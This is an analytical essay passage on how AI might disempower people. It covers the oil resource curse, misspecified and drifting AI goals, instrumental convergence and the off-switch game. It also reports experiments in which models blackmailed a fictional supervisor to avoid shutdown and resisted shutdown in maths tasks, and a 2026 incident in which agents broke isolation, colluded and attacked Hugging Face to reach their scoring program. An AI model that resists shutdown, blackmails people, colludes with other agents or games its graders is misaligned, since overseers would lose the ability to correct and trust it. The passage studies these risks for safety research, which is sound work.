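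Political scientists have studied for decades whether oil harms democracy. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's earlier score. He estimated that oil alone lowered the score by 1.5 points in a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait. The effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

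Two of Ross's results fit the argument about dependence. Exports of food and other crops did not make countries less democratic, and farming employs many more people than drilling does for the same value of exports. Countries that got more of their revenue from taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%.

However, the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Ross's measure also combined taxes on personal income and company profits. A government funded mainly by taxing AI companies would have counted as reliant on taxes, so his result cannot show whether such a government would behave like a rentier state.

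Oil-rich countries may also differ from others in ways that no set of controls captures. Researchers often deal with this by comparing each country with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did so, his result for oil was no longer statistically significant. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo did the same with data going back to 1800 and found no evidence of a curse. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

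Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in *The big oil change* and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also object that one cannot judge oil's effect from Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries without a comparison group. Most of those countries became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

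Lall later revisited this dispute, using statistical estimates to fill in missing data, and his results support Andersen and Ross. But the pattern does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an article in a Columbia University journal, cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This supports the claim that money from outside the population can free a ruler from depending on the people he rules. It is much weaker evidence that an established democracy would decay if it no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

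Andersen and Ross's explanation also implies that the curse depends on governments collecting the money themselves. The United States and China might be able to collect money from their own AI companies. Most other countries would buy AI from abroad, and might be more like the oil producers of the 1950s, whose wealth went mainly to foreign firms. In *Position*, a 2026 paper about taxing the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez note that multinational technology companies already move profits to countries with low taxes. A government that lost its revenue from taxing wages and could not tax those profits would be too poor to serve its citizens, even if it wanted to.

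### Norway found oil after it had built a democracy

Norway is the best-known exception to the curse. About 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, and its public investment fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that the country already had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

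This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before AI took over most work. Norway differs from countries such as Congo in many other ways, as a critic of *The Intelligence Curse* objected, so its institutions may not fully explain its success. But a study of many discoveries supports the same conclusion, and it is better evidence than one success story.

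Norway has also always needed its citizens. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and ministries. Its experience suggests that good institutions can withstand the partial loss of one tie, but no country has yet lost all three, so it is unknown whether they could withstand that.

### Pensioners, principles and constitutions

Retired people are the clearest case of a group that governments serve without needing their work. They receive large transfers in pensions and health care, which politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine's theory allows for this, since votes are one of its two reasons governments care about people.

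Pensioners are an imperfect comparison, however. Most of them used to work, and younger workers support the system partly because they expect to benefit from it. If nobody worked, that bargain between generations would end. But unlike pensioners, a jobless population would form a majority of voters, so a party that proposed to let them starve would lose as long as elections decided who governed.

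Duvenaud worries that governments would not let elections work that way for long. He argues that a government can tolerate protests when most people have jobs to go to, but not when 30% or 40% of the population has time to block the roads every day. It would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since they would no longer need to get to work. On this account, people become a hindrance to the state because politics is the only way left for them to improve their lives.

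Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose their political power because they had become such effective activists. A government could also respond by spending more on them. Rulers in Oman did this with oil money, and a government with a rapidly growing economy could do it more cheaply. If automation made a country ten times richer and schools still used the same resources, a school system that costs 5% of national income today would cost 0.5%. Duvenaud accepts that people might live in luxury for a long time. He expects real danger later, when people and machines have to compete for something scarce, such as land or power.

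Need is also a poor explanation for some of the rights people have won. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, when no war required their support. In the 1830s Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire and paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending. A decades-long moral campaign contributed to abolition, as did slave revolts and economic change. Many countries also protect people who will never be able to work because of a disability. These cases are evidence against the claim that governments respect only useful people. But nearly all the successful campaigns took place in countries that needed the campaigners' labour, taxes or obedience, so it is hard to know what moral conviction could have achieved alone.

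Constitutions exist partly to restrain governments that want to break their promises. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators voted within hours to lift the order, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

### Who would carry out the orders?

The South Korean case also illustrates the main reply to these objections. In its ruling, the court attributed parliament's quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Obedient machines surrounding the building would not have held back in that way.

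Votes, moral principles and constitutions have always needed people to put them into effect. Officials count the ballots, judges decide what the constitution permits, and police officers choose whether to help a president who ignores the judges. Replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems could therefore weaken a constitution even if its text stayed the same.

Nobody has tested these protections without human officials and soldiers, but that does not mean they would fail. Machines might follow the law more faithfully than people do. A police drone that never entered a home without a valid warrant would protect citizens better than an officer who sometimes did. Whether it behaved that way would depend on who wrote its instructions, who could change them, and whether it still pursued the goal it had been given.

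## How do goals slip away from the people who set them?

Premise 5 is that the goals of AI systems will move away from what people want. For example, a police drone with a rule against entering homes without a warrant is safe only while it follows that rule. People may leave something out when they set a goal, or training may produce a different goal from the one they intended. A system may also lose its goal during a long task, and a goal can change as it passes from one person or system to the next.

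### A target that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete target does more harm than good. In its model, people value several features of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. People give a machine a target that includes only some of these features, and the machine raises its score as far as it can.

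Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature left out of the target will be at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if one of these features were above that level, the machine could still turn a little of it into a feature the target includes, so it would not have settled.

Suppose a bottle factory has 100 units of time and money to divide between output, *x*, and giving people a say, *y*, through things such as safety meetings and hearings for the neighbours. People value the split at √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The factory starts out spending 20 units on output and 80 on giving people a say, and its AI system maximises output alone.

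| Output, *x* | Human say, *y* | Value to people, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The system makes people better off at first, and they are no worse off than at the start until output reaches 80. They lose nearly three times as much from the last 5 units of output as they gained from the first 30. An owner who reviewed the system at 50/50 would find it had done well, and might reasonably decide to check it less often.

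The loss in this example stops at 10, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which it has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad, and at least one feature missing from the machine's goal must be able to fall low enough for the damage to outweigh every gain. Suppose *y* is clean water and people value log *x* + log *y*, using natural logarithms. Value is 7.8 with 50 units of each, 4.6 when one unit of water is left, and about 0 when a hundredth of a unit is left. It keeps falling as the water runs out. The machine's ability affects only how soon this happens.

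The theorem assumes that resources do not grow, which strengthens the case for worrying about automation. If AI made the factory four times as productive, it would have 400 units to divide. Putting them all into output would give people a value of 20, more than the 14.1 they could get before, even though they would have no say in decisions. Growth can therefore make up for losing something people like, but not something they need. Whether people need a say in decisions or just like having one is partly a question of values.

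Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the system's target. As the system pursues that target, its value to the designers rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens if the target includes any other two of the four. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell blame real recommendation systems for some of the clickbait, misinformation and addiction online, because those systems often maximise clicks and viewing time.

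This one has the best real-world evidence of the four ways goals slip, partly because it is much older than AI. Any firm that pays bonuses based on a single number risks it, as did the software company that set a target for merged pull requests.

### Revising the target, or keeping it in doubt

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to make the system leave every feature the score omits unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But in the factory example, the system could not move a single unit out of human say, so it could do no good either. It is also hard to protect many features when nobody has listed them.

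The other remedy is to keep revising the target so that it names whatever people currently care about most. If the factory's system shifts 5 units a day and the owner reviews it every six days, the first review comes at 50/50, and he can tell it to stop. If it shifts 80 units a day, people have lost all say before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might waste resources, the only strategy that is sure to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

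The need to change slowly is awkward for organisations that compete on speed. A manager who takes five hours to approve a schedule may look like a hindrance, but during those hours somebody could also notice that the target is wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite an argument by Peter Eckersley that a system should always remain somewhat uncertain about its objective. How much this helps depends on how the system handles its uncertainty. Suppose the factory's system thinks there is a 10% chance that people value human say as much as output and a 90% chance that they value only output. If it acts on those odds, it maximises √*x* + 0.1√*y* and leaves about 1 unit for human say. With even odds, it leaves 20. A system with only slight uncertainty does much more good by asking people what they want, but then it has to wait for an answer.

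*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's target to a contract, which can never cover every situation, and treats the gaps as a fundamental problem rather than a sign of poor engineering. Human employees fill many of these gaps without asking. A factory manager whose contract only requires her to cut costs still knows not to dump waste in the river. The paper recommends building AI that, like her, counts it against an action when a community considers that action wrong. Until AI does this reliably, a firm that replaces her loses a safeguard it may not have known it had.

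### When training teaches the wrong goal

A developer can specify the right goal and still get a system that pursues a different one. Training rewards behaviour, and two different goals may lead to the same behaviour in every training situation.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal because that is what it learned in training. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an AI agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

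*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about a similar mistake. Some systems learn what people want from people's choices, but people choose many things only as means to something else. In the paper's main example, a standard learning method confuses these means with ends, and even slight confusion makes the resulting system do badly by people's own standards.

Suppose a system learns that having $20 is worth 9 points to a man because he usually spends it on a meal worth 10 points. If the system counts those 9 points again for every day he keeps the money, two days of saving score 18, so it will never buy the meal. An AI that runs a company could similarly come to treat market share or computing power as an end in itself, though the company's owners wanted them only as a means to profit.

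Researchers can correct this by training the system in situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin around during training, for example, would teach the agent to look for it. But they can only do this if they already suspect what the agent has confused, and in a company's software there may be thousands of possibilities.

The evidence for mislearned goals is clear in small games but weaker for the language models that companies now use. Critics dispute Christiano's claim that current training gives models the mislearned goal of getting high scores. When a model does the wrong thing, it is often hard to tell whether it has the wrong goal or is just bad at pursuing the right one.

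### Losing the goal during a long task

Goal drift occurs when the goal a system pursues shifts away from the one it was given. A language model starts a task with instructions, but as it works it also takes in a growing record of messages and its own earlier actions. This record may come to influence the model more than the instructions do.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each agent was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different shares. The agent then received emails and news stories promoting the other goal, but no orders to switch to it. The drift score ran from 0, when the agent invested as faithfully as it did without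 this pressure, to 1, the maximum possible drift.

Agents whose instructions simply said to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

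A harder test checked whether agents would keep pursuing an intermediate goal after they should have moved on. Under their instructions, they had to make money first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and switch once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with 64 rounds of making money, but it sometimes failed to sell all those it already held. Other models were also better at not buying the wrong shares than at selling the ones they had.

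The agents seem to have been copying their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agents' past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers consider this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

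In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found that pressure alone hardly affected them. They then had each model take over a task from the older GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from its goal.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Investment fund, 30 rounds of pressure | Only GPT-4o mini drifted |
| Investment fund, taking over after 30 rounds of pressure | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal |
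| Investment fund, taking over after a 32-round temporary goal and a failed switch | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal |
| Hospital queue, taking over after pressure | Most models recovered, but Qwen3-235B did not fully |

After the temporary goal ended, most models correctly identified their current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the old investments. A person who takes over a colleague's work might make the same mistake.

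A drift score measures whether a system keeps to its instructions, which is good for people only if the instructions are good. In the hospital test, agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but were pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifted would therefore have done what most people would want from a hospital.

Values from training can cause drift too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task, but there was no comparable drift when the two values were swapped. GPT-5 mini and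 Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy when their rule was to pass on personal data, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

Some of this looks like good judgement. One comment warned that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law and that nobody should export personal data, and a careful human programmer would also have stopped. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* recommends much the same gap-filling. But the agents could not check whether the warning was genuine, and Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone able to edit the code could use a false warning to control them.

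The easiest way to correct drift is to give clear instructions. Menon and colleagues advise developers to monitor what one agent inherits from another. A system can also check its work at the end, but by then it may have wasted much effort. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead trains a second AI to watch the first and correct it during the task. This is difficult because drift emerges gradually from "locally plausible actions", so no single step looks wrong.

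These experiments are good evidence that researchers can make language models drift, but weaker evidence that models drift in ordinary work, where nobody keeps giving them arguments for the opposite goal. All three used simple choices between two goals, and none included the strongest models of autumn 2026. The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is encouraging, but agents now also do much longer tasks than the ones tested.

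### Instructions passed down a chain

A goal can also change when every system follows its own instructions sensibly. Suppose a customer wants bottles within 10 days. The factory's AI system gives its planning system 9 days to allow for delays, and four more systems each pass on a deadline that is 10% tighter. The system at the end of the chain has less than 6 days, so it skips an inspection to meet a deadline that the customer never set. The customer gets worse bottles, and the factory pays more to make them.

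Alexander's long supply chains, in which companies gradually lose sight of the final customer, work the same way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that shoppers at the end of such a chain might also rely on AI to recommend products. A factory could then get its information about what people want from systems that had also helped decide what they buy.

There is little evidence for this kind of drift in AI. The closest comes from Menon and colleagues' experiments, in which many models adopted the drift of the model before them. But each experiment involved a single handover, so the results do not show whether errors would grow over ten handovers or whether a good model in the chain would correct them. GPT-5.1's results suggest that one reliable model might help a lot.

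One correction is to send the customer's original request along with each instruction, so that the 10-day deadline reaches the last system. Another is to have someone outside the chain compare the finished product with the request. Both get harder if people lose the habit of making such decisions. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, conjectures that institutions that treat human deliberation as an inefficiency will eventually have nobody able to challenge their AI systems. In the paper's simulation, this happens after 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and 25 to 35 years with some, but those figures come from the paper's equations, not from observations of real institutions.

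### When people's own judgement moves

A person can correct a goal only if she can tell that the result is not what she wanted. If her beliefs and values have shifted towards the AI's advice, she may see nothing to correct.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shifts in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Merely following advice does not count, nor does losing a skill she no longer needs.

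A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, an AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might ask it to make decisions in many parts of her life.

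Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for those on health or on society and culture, and below 1% for those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

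Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written. Some regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The estimate is rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, two ratings chosen at random would be that close about 63% of the time. Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, about 50,000 of the 76,000 would be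 mistakes. But the study also misses anyone who later regretted a decision and never told Claude, so it may undercount actual harm.

In the study, what people liked was not always good for them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They did so less often than average when they had acted against their own values, probably because they knew something had gone wrong. A company that trained its AI on these ratings would be using an incomplete target, like the factory that counts only output.

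Anthropic's training may not have this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores an AI's answers during training, on 360 conversations designed to draw out harmful answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often the answers were harmful.

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The researchers could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating their conversations.

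The study does not compare Claude with human advisers. Friends also take sides in quarrels, and horoscopes also encourage false beliefs, so some of these people might have done no better without AI. Most of the worrying cases involved private life rather than control of a company or a state. They matter more to premise 5 if people bring the same habits to work. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflected their human members' values.

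An assistant could help by asking a user what matters to her before telling her what to do. Developers could also ask people weeks later whether they still agreed with a decision, and train on those answers instead of an immediate thumbs-up. This might not work, because a person whose judgement has changed may still be satisfied with the decision.

Someone who notices that a goal has slipped must still be able to change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising a machine's target works, but their proof depends on the machine not hindering the person who makes the revisions.

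## Do AI systems treat people as obstacles?

Suppose the owner of the bottle factory sees that his AI system has pursued output at everyone else's expense, and he tries to switch it off. The system can't make bottles once it is off, so if making bottles is its only goal, it has a reason to stop him, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Premise 6 is that AI systems, or institutions that run on them, will act on reasons like this.

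### An argument without malice

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. For example, a system meant to make bottles may try to stay switched on so that it can keep making them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the "instrumental convergence thesis".

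The argument that AI systems will treat people as obstacles assumes that advanced systems will have goals and plan ahead to reach them. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it stays on, keeps the same goal and has plenty of resources, and a capable system will recognise this and act on it. People can switch it off, change its goal or use resources it could use itself, so it has a reason to bypass or remove them whenever doing so would hinder its goal less than tolerating them. In a footnote, Bostrom says that humans might be threats to such a system and "certainly constitute physical resources."

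Many critics reject the idea that machines have drives. Ellis Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, thinks we imagine AI rising against us because we credit it with human emotions. Cashmore allows, though, that an unfeeling system could develop tendencies towards self-preservation if it modified its own code to compete for resources. A Utrecht University blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), dismisses the drives in its title. But Omohundro used "drives" only for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Bostrom dislikes the word for the same reason the critics do. He points out that people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

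A better objection is that an AI system may not pursue any goal for long enough to have a reason to preserve itself. Bostrom's case for self-preservation covers only goals that extend into the future, and a chatbot that stops after answering a question has no such goal. This objection is weaker for agents that work on one task for days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, considers goal-oriented behaviour very likely in such systems (*The Problem*, 2024).

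The claim that *most* goals favour staying on is harder to defend if a system has several goals at once, a possibility that David Thorstad (2026) raises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If the factory's system values both making bottles and respecting its owner's wishes, resisting him serves one goal and violates the other. What it does then depends on the weight of each goal, which the argument leaves unspecified. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe for humanity would ruin a great many goals. An argument that self-preservation leads to disaster has to assume that the system cares little about people or cares more about something else.

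Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one whose goal is to promote human welfare. But companies train models on human writing and on people's judgements of good behaviour, which may give the models some regard for people, however imperfectly. The draft philosophy paper *Instrumental Convergence?* observes that Bostrom recommends humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about the means it would choose.

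People also disagree about whether an AI system with a limited goal would keep acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that even a machine designed to make exactly 32 paperclips might not be harmless once it has made them, because it could keep checking its count forever, using more and more resources, if checking had no downside for its goal. He also accepts that a system without easy ways to gather resources might not gather them, and that powerful rivals would complicate his argument.

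Finally, a system has reason to act against people only if doing so serves its goal better than cooperating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner will stop the system before it finishes a job, and he will certainly stop it if it tries to prevent this and fails. If it cooperates, it finishes 90% of the time, so resisting is better only if it works more than 90% of the time. A system that could outwit the owner half the time would do better to cooperate, but if an upgrade raised that to 95%, it would do better to resist, even though its goal hadn't changed.

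Bostrom warns that a system that cooperated because cooperation served its goals could take "a sinister turn" once circumstances changed. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave, unless the weak system behaved well because of its values.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine would not disable its off switch if it wanted what is good for a person but was unsure what that is. In the paper's game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

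Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 10% chance of costing her 20. On average, acting alone is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

and switching off is worth 0. If the person is a perfect judge, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot gains 2 by leaving the switch alone, because her decision tells it something it did not know.

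Now suppose she makes the wrong decision in 20% of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring to her is then worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8

which is less than 7. A robot that wants only what is good for her now has a reason to disable the switch. By its own calculation she has become a hindrance, and she would be one even if she were right four times out of five.

Whether the robot should ask her depends as much on its own confidence as on her skill. The last column of the table shows how high her error rate can be before the robot would do better not to ask her.

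| Chance that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs in 20% of cases | Highest error rate worth tolerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 (switching off is better, at 0) | 5 | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right will defer only to someone who is almost never wrong. If it were completely certain, it would gain nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and it would prefer not to defer to anyone who made mistakes. A human reviewer likewise becomes a hindrance as an AI becomes more accurate, but here the machine itself calculates whether to defer.

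A machine would sometimes be right to keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. The danger is that a very capable system might treat adults the same way, whether or not that is justified.

The robot's choice also depends on the kind of mistake people make. In the paper's model, people err mostly when little is at stake. If the person in the example wrongly stopped 20% of good actions but let only 6% of bad ones through, deferring to her would be worth about 7.1, just enough for the robot to keep the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

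Designers could make a robot less certain about what people want, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what a person wants only from her decision. If it could learn this another way, it might disable its off switch, get the information, and then decide for itself.

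The game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human. A factory system designed only to maximise bottle output would learn nothing useful from an owner who stopped the line to protect a worker, however good his judgement, because the stop would be a mistake by the system's measure. Current language models do not do calculations like these before they act, so the game describes a possible incentive, and experiments are needed to show whether real systems respond to it.

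### Can a machine just do as it is told?

Another approach is to build a system that stops when people ask, whatever it thinks of their judgement. Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that this is hard. He imagined a system that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, press the button itself or leave it alone. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the system will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown. One assumption is that the system does not mind manipulating the button and cares only about the results.

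Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picked something up on a walk and dropped it when he asked. The dog wanted to eat it, but not once Thorstad had objected. A machine might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. The problem would still not be trivial, because the machine would also need to avoid preventing people from asking. Thorstad believes that several of the proposed technical solutions would make AI systems much worse at their work, and that developers should find out how serious resistance to shutdown is before adopting those solutions.

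### Blackmail in a fictional office

An AI system can harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goal or because it treats them as obstacles, and separating the two helps in judging the evidence. If a system running a factory pollutes a river because its target leaves out the river, the harm is a side effect, since the people downstream play no part in its plan. A system treats someone as an obstacle when its plan includes deceiving, pressuring or removing that person because they could block it. This doesn't require hatred, and the system might treat a locked door in much the same way.

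By this test, the best-known experiment does show an AI system treating a person as an obstacle. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. As Thorstad recounts, it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In other versions of the experiment, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goal did not conflict with the company's. Some let a fictional person die. Warnings in the instructions did not reliably prevent this behavior.

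The model treated the supervisor as an obstacle in the full sense, since it tried to blackmail him into changing his decision. But the researchers' scenario contained little besides a threat and a secret, and a model trained on many thrillers might choose blackmail because such stories usually continue that way. The experiment is good evidence that a model can reason its way to blackmail, but much weaker evidence of how often one would do so in an ordinary office, where most emails are routine.

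### Do models resist being switched off?

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test in which the models had no person to threaten. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose results Thorstad examines in detail, asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a program to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

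The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction said to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when it said shutdown took priority over everything else.

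A team at Google DeepMind thought the models might have been confused about what people wanted. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning showed it misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and that it stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting when the team told them exactly how to shut down.

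Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown would delete them so that a more capable system could replace them. If the models had been resisting because they wanted to survive, this should have made them resist more. Researchers on both sides have since largely agreed that the models were trying to complete the task, not showing a general urge to survive.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument does not depend on a survival instinct. They claimed that a system would avoid shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task, which is a fair description of what the models did. The DeepMind results do show that the tendency was easy to counteract in this setting, at least for someone who had anticipated the problem and written the right sentence.

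The two experiments also seem to conflict, since the prospect of replacement led to blackmail in one and made no difference in the other. This may be because DeepMind's models were clearly asked to shut down, while Claude 4 discovered its supervisor's plan by reading his emails. If so, models might accept an order to stop but still interfere with people who are only thinking of giving one.

Thorstad is not convinced that this evidence bears much on catastrophe. Palisade tested a single kind of task in which resisting shutdown could not hurt anybody, most of the resistance came from one model, and nobody has shown that a model would resist when staying on would lead to disaster. He is right that it is a large step from maths problems to catastrophe. The test also involved no person, so by the definition above it shows models continuing a task despite an unclear instruction, not treating anyone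 as an obstacle.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Both experiments used models from 2025. Evidence about newer models comes largely from two incidents in July 2026, neither of which was a deliberate test of how AI agents treat people.

The first was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible because of design errors. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The three investigators, two of whom work for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do,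 spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
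| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Curiosity about what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the software they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

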